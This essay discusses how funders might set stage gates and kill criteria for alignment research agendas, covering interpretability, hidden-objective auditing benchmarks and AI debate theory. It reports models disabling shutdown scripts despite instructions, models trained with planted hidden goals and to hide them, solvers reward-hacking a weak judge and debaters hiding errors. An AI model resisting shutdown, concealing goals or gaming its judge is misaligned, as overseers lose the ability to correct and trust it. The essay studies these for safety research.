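| ARIA's machine-learning award | Outside progress made the work unnecessary | Criteria for choosing a team | ARIA cancelled the award and moved £18 million to tools |
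| MIRI's 2017 research | Progress was too slow | No published criterion | Some staff left, and others changed projects |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | The organisation changed | A four-year goal | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Anthropic's interpretability goal | None so far | A date with no published consequence | The research continues |

The groups overlap. MIRI's leaders judged its progress too slow partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive soon, which was a judgement about the outside world. DeepMind's team also said that newer models behaved in more interesting ways, which made other research more attractive. The table includes only cases that organisations or their former staff chose to discuss, so it may miss agendas that shrank as their researchers found other jobs.

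The triggers also differ in how well an outsider can check them. Kantamneni and colleagues published their code, so others can repeat much of the work behind their result about SAEs. METR's measurements are public, but ARIA's conclusion from them was a forecast. Nobody outside MIRI could examine most of the research that its leaders had lost hope in. Judging OpenAI's decision as a research decision would require knowing what the team would have achieved with the computing power it was promised.

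DeepMind's and ARIA's reasons were more alike than they appear in the table. Both compared a specialised approach with an alternative that needed fewer resources and looked good enough. DeepMind could test its alternative immediately, while ARIA expected general-purpose models to provide one within the life of the project. A review that looked only at the researchers' progress could have missed the problem in both cases, because SAEs were improving by their usual measures and ARIA's applicants hadn't yet had a chance to show results.

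## What evidence could decide a gate when the deliverable is insight?

A gate for research like that on sparse autoencoders needs evidence that a team with a mistaken idea would be unlikely to produce. Gatekeepers could ask for a prediction made before the experiment, a result that beats a baseline, the recovery of a hidden answer, a replication, a theorem, or a decision that somebody changed because of the work, though all of these can mislead.

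### Predictions made in advance

A team that understands something about a model should be able to predict how the model will behave in an untested case. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers faced such a case when Gemini 2.5 Pro, partway through a list of maths problems, was told that it would be shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown.

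After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers hypothesised that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. If so, telling it that shutdown took priority over the maths should end the behaviour. They added that instruction, and Gemini complied every time.

How much a correct prediction proves depends on how likely the same result would be if the explanation were wrong. Suppose reviewers give an explanation a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the predicted result is 90% likely if it is. If the result has probability r when the explanation is wrong, then after a success the chance that the explanation is right is

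0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.9r)

The chance rises from 10% to only 11% if the result was 80% likely anyway, but to 50% if the result was 10% likely anyway. The Gemini result probably falls between these cases, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might also give way to a firmer instruction.

Reviewers should also ask how the team found what it tested. In another project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers found SAE features that seemed to respond to people and places the model knew about. Strengthening or weakening these features could make the model invent facts or decline to answer simple questions. Many crude changes to a model's activations would also disrupt its answers, but the team gave this result more weight because the researchers had found the features without looking for anything related to declining to answer.

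A team that wants to use a prediction at a gate should give it to the gatekeepers in writing before testing it. Otherwise the team can run ten experiments and describe the one that worked as the test of its theory.

### A real goal and a stand-in for it

The DeepMind team's method, published in December 2025, begins with a North Star, the team's term for a real goal on the way to making advanced AI go well. One example is to stop models from behaving differently when they know they are being tested. Researchers can't try this on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, such as suppressing the behaviour in a current model that shows it. They try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt, reading the model's reasoning and training a linear probe. They develop a new method only if these fail, so they know the baseline before they have built anything they might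 want to defend.

The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need another task. Gatekeepers can apply this test before a stage begins, when nobody knows the result. It would have shown that reconstruction error was a weak measure of SAEs.

But reasonable people can answer the question differently. Marks thought that even a perfect SAE might have lost the harmful-request test, so he would have learned less from a success than Nanda would have. So the gatekeepers should answer the question themselves as well as ask the team.

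Researchers can fix the task and leave the method open. In one project, every example in a model's training data contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. They tried several methods that failed, and also switched datasets, before they succeeded by removing the parts of the model's activations that represented the unwanted concept. A gate based on the results of their first method would have stopped the project before then.

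Exploratory work begins without a proxy task, so the DeepMind team limits it with a time box, usually two weeks, in which researchers can follow their curiosity. At the end, they should discuss the work with somebody outside the project and look for a proxy task, or at least a testable prediction, that would validate their findings. If they can't find one, the team recommends at most one extension, with its own deadline. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) says that most things a researcher could try are not fruitful, so people need a way to "fail fast".

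The two weeks apply to one approach, and a researcher can spend the next two weeks on another approach to the same problem. The team says that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer. It chose two weeks based on experience and does not compare that with other lengths.

### Looking for a planted secret

Gatekeepers can also test an interpretability method on a question whose answer somebody already knows. In the 2025 hidden-objective audit, Marks and colleagues used additional training to give a language model a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. One technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. Another was to give the model plain text to continue, without the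 usual conversation format.

This is good evidence because the organisers can check the answer, so a persuasive presentation won't help a team that has found the wrong goal. But the auditors also had a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the goal, which were obviously suspicious. The DeepMind team admired the experiment but pointed out that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search through those documents. The team doubted that such a search would work on a model that had acquired a goal by accident.

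Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained a model to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, but its other tools varied. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

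| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Investigations in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote as the user, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Replies the researchers' agent began and the model finished, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
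| A steering vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools did well when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent, which used them too little, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A team could therefore honestly show gatekeepers a tool that works in a demonstration but would not help a real investigation.

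SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. This casts some doubt on the DeepMind team's earlier claim that SAEs do well at extracting a hidden goal. *AuditBench* tested only one way of showing SAE features to one fairly small agent, so the result isn't conclusive, but anyone seeking funding to use SAEs in audits should now have to show that they help in a test like this.

The way researchers plant a secret affects how easy it is to find. When they trained a model on documents describing its behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations. The same tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and its benefit mostly disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. A goal that a model acquired by accident might resemble neither kind of planted secret.

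The agent also knew that every model was hiding something, so these success rates don't measure false alarms. If a gate depended on such a test, the organisers should include some ordinary models and count how often the team wrongly concludes that they are hiding something.

### Replications and changed decisions

Other laboratories could not repeat the best nanotube measurements, which was an early warning about that research. Repeating an AI experiment can be much cheaper, because researchers can share models and code. But running the same code on the same model mostly checks for mistakes, so a second team learns more by trying a different model. When Palisade researchers repeated the shutdown experiment with some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the instructions made the priority clear. Confusion may therefore explain Gemini's behaviour but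 not that of the Codex models.

When somebody changes a decision because of the research, that is evidence that the result mattered to a person with something at stake. After Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company could no longer take the model's perfect test score at face value. Potts writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier to find a better classifier design.

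A mistaken result can also change decisions. The vector used on Sonnet might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour, which would have raised the rate of misbehaviour by itself. The DeepMind team doesn't believe this happened but says it is important to check. Judging research by its influence also favours teams that work beside decision-makers, since a small nonprofit with an equally good finding may have nobody to act on it.

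### The case for ambitious interpretability

Within days of DeepMind's post, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which the DeepMind team had given up. Gao is on OpenAI's interpretability team but was giving a personal view.

Gao argues first that some questions are hard to answer from behaviour. A scheming model and a well-behaved one may give the same answers, and only understanding how they work would tell them apart. Gao's second argument is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models, so researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it will stop working. A proxy task offers limited protection against this, because a method nobody understands can pass on today's models and fail on later ones.

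Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can identify a circuit, the part of a network that they think produces a behaviour, then disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, the circuit for one simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit involved over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

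The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the team trains new models that are easier to interpret, while the 2022 study explained an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but expects that researchers will be able to extend the method to existing models.

Measures of this kind are better than reconstruction error, since a wrong circuit should fail them, but Gao says the strictest ones give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. Gao takes this to mean the field has plenty of room to improve, but a gatekeeper who sees zero two years in a row can't tell a promising agenda from a hopeless one. Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and the gatekeeper has to decide whether progress on those will ever lead to anything. The DeepMind team says ambitious work should face the same test as everything else, which is whether it helps on tasks.

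One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal was possible, because a model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to provide a better explanation than simpler methods do. Another commenter thought an agenda should count as promising if it could yield useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Annual gates would suit such an agenda badly, and a two-week time box would be even worse.

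The DeepMind team warns that researchers can become too good at proxy tasks. A lie detector that flags a model only when it writes that it is about to lie would do very well on a test full of such admissions, but it would miss a model that deceived people without saying so. The team advises researchers to keep asking how the task differs from the real goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it stops being a good guide. At a gate, someone outside the project team should approve the replacement, because a team that is doing badly on the old task will also want a new one.

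A commenter on DeepMind's post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team concedes that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected curiosity, though its members disagree about how much of this research to fund. The team thinks some researchers should work this way, but too many already do because they enjoy it. Neither side has counted the discoveries each approach produced or the years it wasted.

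### An argument with one error in a thousand steps

Gates are harder to apply to theory, because a theorist may have no experiment to report for years. AI debate is a useful example. Researchers working on its theory ran into an apparently fatal problem in 2020, and later work made progress on it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. The judge may be unable to check a long argument, but one debater can point to a weak step in the other's argument, then to a weak step in the defence of that step, until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to check. A debate over thousands of lines of code might come down to which version of one library is installed. In theory, a judge could use such debates to settle problems far too hard to solve alone, but the proof of this assumed that the debaters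 had unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the idea in *Debate update*, using human debaters, physics problems and judges who knew little physics. Dishonest debaters found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, one debater used "the iceberg" to include the air bubble inside it at one point and exclude the bubble at another. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which didn't know how the argument had developed since. Because the debaters were human, a teammate who had read only the early part of the debate played the copy.

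The researchers couldn't find a rule to stop a trick they called the obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, F:

1. The debater chooses another claim, A, that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, but neither debater knows which.
2. The debater then defends each assertion with two more, chosen in the same way. There are now four assertions, and still only one of them is false.
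3. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and one is false.

If the judge checks one assertion, the chance of catching the error is about 0.1%. The honest debater knows that F is false and that the argument must contain an error, but can't say where. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says can be trusted and the other says probably contains a mistake.

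The logic of this example is sound, but the evidence that the trick works in ordinary arguments was informal. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said they had mostly judged these by eye and had not established the result in a way that should convince other people. She had nevertheless stopped working on debate. She thought rule changes had fixed the earlier problems, but that this one would need a completely different approach.

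### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a partial answer by changing the rules after all. The second debater no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
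4. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can check what is left.

Alice takes points from Bob in proportion to the size of his mistake if she is right about its direction, and loses that many points if she is wrong. Before the final check, the scoring depends on whether Bob's probabilities agree from one round to the next.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. He can still say that the whole argument fails, because his probabilities allow for exactly one false claim. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. On average she gets

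0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so hiding the error from everyone, including herself, earns her nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities without much more computation than Alice uses, provided each step has few claims. Their bound on his computation includes a factor of 64 if there are two claims at each step and more than a billion if there are ten.

The protocol also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If she has a correct argument that needs all ten claims, a dishonest Bob can also give each claim 90% and say the argument fails. She knows every claim is true, but each of his probabilities is only slightly wrong. The proof therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

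ρ is 10 for a chain of ten claims that must all be true. It is 4 for the conclusion that most studies favor a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of layers in the argument. With three layers, the guaranteed minimum is 1/256 for the drug conclusion and 1/10,000 for the chain, which could be a faint signal to train on.

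The protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) may reject a true answer if Alice, the prover, can't find a stable argument for it. Barnes and Christiano had wanted to distinguish fragile honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but this protocol rejects both. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

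Even so, reviewers could have seen progress by comparing what each protocol required:

| Debate protocol | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal, 2018 | Debaters with unlimited computing power | Protection against errors that real debaters can't find |
| "Doubly efficient" debate, 2024 | A debater who writes out the whole argument in a form people can judge | The ability to examine only a small part of a huge argument |
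| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | A stable argument whose parts the honest debater can answer | True answers that have only fragile arguments |

A theorem can mislead gatekeepers by being wrong or by being right about an ideal situation that never occurs. The first version of this one was wrong because the preprint defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem shows that honesty is the best strategy for debaters who play well enough, but it doesn't show that training will produce such debaters.

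In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train debaters using questions about long passages of text. The debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a basic mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. They may be right, but their model was very small, with one billion parameters, and a failed test at that scale is a weak reason to stop. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the theory it tries to win.

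Researchers have had better results with a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to fool it, and the solver's true accuracy rose and then fell. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best from training on the correct answers.

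Some of the critics' success came from alarming language. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws, and that accuracy collapsed in early runs until they limited the length of its criticism. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate gave better results than hearing from one AI adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Neither experiment shows whether prover-estimator debate would defeat obfuscated arguments in practice.

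### What a gate in 2020 should have said

A "go" in 2020 would have funded more human debates and rule changes, but Barnes and Christiano already thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be a better way to study the problem. Killing the whole agenda would have been too strong a response to an informal result, even one that revealed a serious problem.

Their own post supported a better decision. They wrote that researchers needed either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters could reliably find flaws, or a way to trust what a model had learned from data without debating it. A good gate would have ended the human experiments, put any large training project on hold, and paid one or two theorists to look for the restricted class. It could have restarted the work once someone proved that a debater with ordinary computing power can't gain by hiding an error. Prover-estimator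 debate roughly meets that condition, because stable arguments are a restricted class. However, Bob beats a dishonest Alice without finding the flaw.

The deadline would have been harder to choose. If the gatekeepers had given the theorists two years, they would have stopped them long before the 2024 and 2025 results. A funder can give a small theoretical project a much longer deadline than a large experiment, because each extra year costs so little.

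If one organisation had killed its debate research, it might not have mattered much. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes continued work at Anthropic and New York University, and Irving, who had helped to invent debate, was still working on it in 2025. In 2023, a reviewer might have taken his persistence for escalation of commitment. The later theorem makes it look wise, but does not show that researchers should always persist, because agendas that hit a similar problem and never recovered are much less likely to get a paper about it. Debate itself may still turn out not to work.

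Now that researchers can test debate on models, they can try out a set of rules in a stage that needs less compute before starting a full training run. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes a substitute for training, in which a model produces several answers and the researchers keep the one that scores best. In the paper's first tests, improving both debaters was no better than improving one of them against a fixed critic, which is useful to know before building a system that trains both.

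### Work that fits gates badly

Researchers often can't specify the result of early exploration in advance. The DeepMind researchers say Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has been unusually successful at this kind of work. In one project Lindsey supervised, the researchers started by asking what a model's "assistant" character is and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent that character. Only then could they set a proper test, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a proxy task.

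It attributes much of this success to good judgement and to early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover, and says most researchers are unlikely to have either. This is probably true, but a gatekeeper can't easily tell which researchers have good judgement before they have found something. For exploration, it is safer to limit the time and money and to ask for a testable claim only at the end.

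Theory fits stage gates badly when it has no intermediate results. Researchers working on debate could show that each new theorem rested on more realistic assumptions than the last, and an outsider could look for counterexamples. Other theories may offer nothing to check until they are nearly complete. Reviewers of such work must rely on the opinions of experts, who are often the theorists' friends or rivals. A funder can instead decide how many theorists it can afford, as Bell Laboratories did with its freest researchers, without pretending that it can judge each year's progress.

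Questions about systems that don't exist yet are the hardest to gate. Future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, so nobody could read their reasoning to look for deception. The DeepMind team considers this problem extremely important but thinks researchers know too little about such models to study it productively. It usually recommends waiting when the available proxy tasks are this poor. At a gate, that would be a "hold" until a suitable model arrives. But the model may already be in use by the time researchers have learned how to study it.

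## What would written gate criteria for an alignment agenda look like?

The nearest real model is the call for proposals that ARIA issued in June 2025, when it wanted an organisation to run its £18 million machine-learning project. ARIA didn't know which technical approaches would work. Its April 2025 call for the planning phase says that "figuring this out is the point" of the research. In the June call, it therefore asked applicants five technical questions:

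1. Which research directions or hypotheses would they try, and what made each one promising and difficult?
2. How would they use AI to speed up their own research?
3. How would they divide money, computing power and staff among the project's four technical goals?
4. What would they measure for each goal, and how well did off-the-shelf tools already do?
5. How did they expect those measurements to change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI?

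ARIA encouraged applicants to list many hypotheses and told them they would want to drop most of these. This takes little effort and makes stopping easier, because a team that has predicted that eight of its ten ideas will fail has little reason to be embarrassed when the first one does.

The last two questions provide most of what a kill criterion needs. Suppose an off-the-shelf AI model can write a correct mathematical description of a small power grid in 30% of test cases. The team forecasts that general AI progress will raise this to 50% within a year, and that its own system will reach 75%. A year later the system scores 70%, more than double the original baseline. But if the newest off-the-shelf model scores 68%, the team's lead is two percentage points, compared with the 25 it forecast. A useful criterion would end the work if the team's lead over the best off-the-shelf tool at the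 gate was below, say, ten points. This would require measuring the baseline again at the gate, and ARIA asked for it only at the start.

ARIA left the rest for later, when the winner would settle its milestones and start sending light quarterly reports. The call set no score at which the team would drop a hypothesis, and named no one to make that decision. Applicants could use up to 40 pages for questions about their organisation, but only 10 for the technical ones.

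The two agendas below fill in those missing parts. Both are inventions, and so are their budgets, dates and thresholds.

### First illustration: a method for finding planted objectives

A team at a nonprofit thinks it can find a model's hidden goal by reading the model's activations. It proposes three stages, each with a test on models in which somebody has planted a goal.

| Stage | Budget and deadline | What the team does | The agenda ends if |
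|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a signal? | £60,000, 30 April 2027 | Applies the method to 12 practice models | A reader who sees only the method's output picks the right objective from a list of ten for fewer than 4 models |
| 2. Does it help an auditor? | £400,000, 31 December 2027 | Gives the method to an AI auditor, which investigates 60 new models | The auditor finds fewer than 6 more objectives than the same auditor with the best existing tools |
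| 3. Does it help with other people's models? | £1.5 million, 31 December 2028 | Repeats the test on 60 models that another organisation has built | The auditor finds fewer than 11 more objectives |

A reader who guessed in the first stage would get four or more right about one time in forty. No stage can begin unless the answer to all of these must-meet questions is yes:

- Will the planted objectives stay secret from the team until the test is over?
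- Has somebody filed the rules for judging the answers before the first run?
- Will both auditors get the same AI model, time and computing budget?
- Would a pass make the decider more confident that the method can find an objective nobody planted?

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) has already run a test on roughly these terms in medicine. The researchers planted three kinds of flaw in the output of models trained on real patient data and asked a language model to find them. The language model had to report its findings in a form that a program could check, and the researchers committed to the judging rules before any run, which left little room to read a vague answer generously.

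The full criterion for the gate after the second stage might read:

*If by 31 December 2027 the auditor with the method has not found at least 6 more of the 60 planted objectives than the auditor with the best existing tools, or if it has reported a hidden objective in more than 6 of 60 ordinary models, the head of evaluations will end the agenda. Five more counts as a failure. The researchers will join the monitoring team on 1 February, on their existing contracts.*

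The head of evaluations controls the budget and did not propose the agenda. If she ends the agenda, the organisation keeps the test models, the code and the baseline results, and the team gets four paid weeks to write up what went wrong. The objectives in any unused models should stay secret because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, nobody can repeat an audit with people who have learned the model's objective.

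The words "best existing tools" matter because a new method that succeeded in 50% of *AuditBench* investigations would beat ordinary chat (35.5%) but do worse than the best extra tool (58.0%).

The mix of test models matters as much. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model in *AuditBench* and 22.2% of the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The head of evaluations, not the team, should therefore set the mix before the stage begins.

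Even a well-chosen mix leaves open whether the results carry over to goals that nobody planted, a doubt that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also raises. The third stage could include a few models that developed an unwanted behavior by accident. They would be too few to produce a meaningful score, but a complete failure on them should worry the head of evaluations.

### Why the test needs 60 models

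Building 60 models with different objectives is expensive, and the team will probably suggest 20. Suppose it gets its way, and the auditor finds 13 objectives with the new method and 8 with existing tools. That is 65% against 40%, which sounds decisive. A standard check divides the gap between the two success rates by the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

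Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p is their average and n is the number of models for each method. Researchers usually want z to be about 2 or more. With 20 models per method, z is 0.25 ÷ 0.158, or about 1.6. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 11% of the time. With 60 models per method and the same success rates (39 objectives against 24), z is about 2.7, and under the same assumption such a gap would appear less than 1% of the time.

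The formula assumes that every result is independent. Letting both auditors investigate the same models breaks this assumption, but it does little harm and usually makes the comparison more precise. Reusing objectives, as *AuditBench* does with its four versions of each behaviour, is a bigger problem. Suppose the team's 60 models were four versions each of 15 objectives, and an auditor that found an objective in one version always found it in the other three. The test would then provide only as much evidence as 15 independent models, and z would fall to 1.4.

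Investigating one model many times doesn't solve this either. *AuditBench* includes a model that is secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 investigations with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the help of an SAE, a difference that again gives a z of about 2.7. But SAEs gave little benefit across the benchmark, and three other tools exposed the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations. A team that wanted to justify more work on SAEs, and could choose its evidence after the test, would choose the result for this model.

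The threshold determines how often the gate makes each kind of mistake. The table assumes that existing tools find 40% of objectives and that a good method would find 65%.

| Number of models | Extra objectives the method must find | Chance that a useless method passes | Chance that the gate kills a good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 31% | 13% |
| 20 | 7 | 2% | 69% |
| 60 | 6 | 15% | 4% |
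| 60 | 11 | 3% | 20% |

No threshold works well with 20 models. A lenient one lets through nearly a third of useless methods, and a strict one kills two-thirds of good ones. With 60 models, the organisation can use the lenient threshold before the £1.5 million stage and the strict one at the end. A good method would survive both gates about 77% of the time and a useless one less than 1% of the time, as long as each gate uses new models.

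A method that really adds ten percentage points, instead of 25, would fail the last gate about four times in five. The organisation has to decide in advance whether it can do without such a method or should pay for a larger test.

### Second illustration: a theory that rests on one conjecture

Some theoretical agendas depend on an unproved statement, such as the one the Alignment Research Center published in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. As an illustration, a circuit might scramble 15-bit strings in a way that another circuit could undo. Of the 32,768 possible strings, 1,024 end in five zeros. If the scrambling were random, about 32 of those would still end in five zeros afterward, and the chance that none would is roughly one in 100 trillion.

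Some circuits have this property. The Center conjectures that each of them has some structure that explains why, and that an efficient program, called a verifier, can accept the circuit when given a short piece of advice about that structure. For 99% of random circuits, no advice should make the verifier accept. The Center hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks in a similar way, and says that a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith in that idea and change research direction.

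The invented agenda has a conjecture of the same sort, and two theorists to work on it:

| Stage | Budget and deadline | What the theorists do | The agenda ends if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the conjecture | £50,000, 31 March 2027 | Write it down precisely, list everything that depends on it, and pay for AI attempts to prove and refute it | Two outside theorists judge that every version is trivial or irrelevant to the agenda |
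| 2. Test it on simple cases | £500,000, 30 September 2028 | Build a verifier and publish it for others to attack | The verifier has not helped to explain a single simple case, or outsiders have broken every version |
| 3. Use it | £2 million, 30 September 2030 | Predict rare failures in small trained networks | The predictions are no better than those from running the network on random inputs, at the same computing cost |

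The two must-meet questions differ from those for the auditing method. Can the team name a decision it would make differently if the conjecture were false? Has the organisation paid somebody outside the team to look for a counterexample? The research director, who did not propose the agenda, answers both questions and makes the decision at each gate. If she stops the work, the organisation keeps the precise statements, the verifiers, any counterexamples and a list of the approaches that failed. Both theorists receive six months' salary to give them time to find other work.

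The baseline in the last stage comes from the Center's own research. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes the Center's goal of estimating how a network behaves from its weights, at least as efficiently as by running it on random samples. The Center can do better than sampling for one simple kind of network with random weights. It has made much less progress on networks with learned structure, where it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The researcher writes that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag".

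He doesn't say how long failure has to continue. The invented agenda sets a deadline of 18 months, although that figure is a guess. The Alignment Research Center has also launched a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms. Gatekeepers who can't follow the theory could still learn something if outsiders with no stake in it beat the team.

### Proof, refutation and silence

**A proof** should start a stage of checking and understanding, with perhaps three months and £60,000, before anyone releases the £2 million. In February 2026, OpenAI published one of its models' attempts at ten research problems. OpenAI initially thought the solution to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after experts examined it. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, removes that risk, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the one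 the agenda needs. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about a later result.

A correct proof may also leave everyone as puzzled as before. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career working towards a proof, and found this one bewildering. An agenda that aims to explain neural networks needs people to understand the ideas in a proof as well as know that the statement is true.

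The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its conjecture might be true for unsatisfying reasons. Perhaps a verifier could pass the test through clever sampling, without pointing to any structure. The research director should therefore release the £2 million only if the proof suggests a usable method and somebody outside the team can explain why it works.

**A refutation** should pause all dependent work the same day. One theorist and one outsider then get eight weeks to determine whether the counterexample defeats the idea or only its wording. The Center allows that a counterexample to its own conjecture might defeat only the wording. The team may repair the conjecture once, with the research director's approval, and a refutation of the repaired version ends the agenda. Without that limit, the theorists could keep adjusting the statement for years.

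The list of dependent work from the first stage matters when an assumption behind that work is overturned. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Many claims that a problem is too hard to solve quickly rest on that hypothesis, so a refutation would force researchers to revisit some of them. An organisation with an up-to-date list can find the affected projects in an afternoon.

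The hardest outcome to interpret is having neither a proof nor a disproof. The Center thinks that its conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. In that case, a kill criterion that required a proof by 2028 would end the agenda even though the conjecture was true. But the Center thinks somebody could find a particular verifier that probably works, so the second stage requires a verifier instead of a proof.

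A conjecture can be false even if nobody has found a counterexample for a long time. Mathematicians had studied the Jacobian conjecture since 1884, but in July 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model found a counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that computer searches had confirmed the conjecture for polynomials in two variables up to degree 100, but the counterexample has three variables. A team that reports a growing number of confirmed cases should therefore have to explain why it expects the unconfirmed ones to be similar.

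### When an AI model can attempt the proof

Until recently, a funder who set a deadline for a theorem was guessing how many years a few specialists would need. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They estimate that each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The £5,000 that the theorists might spend on AI attempts in their first stage would pay for at least six attempts at those prices.

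One failed attempt says little, since more than nine in ten of OpenAI's failed. Suppose half of all such problems are within reach of current methods, and one attempt settles a fifth of those. One attempt in ten then succeeds, which is close to OpenAI's rate. After a failure, the chance that the team's conjecture is within reach is

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44

so it has fallen only from 50% to 44%. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so a team that tries harder might also do better.

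OpenAI's problems were mostly well known and had defeated many people, but a conjecture that only three people have worked on might be much easier. If one attempt settled four-fifths of the reachable problems of that kind, a failure would lower the chance that the conjecture is reachable from 50% to 17%. Trying the next model adds more than repeating the attempt with the same one, which is likely to get stuck in the same place.

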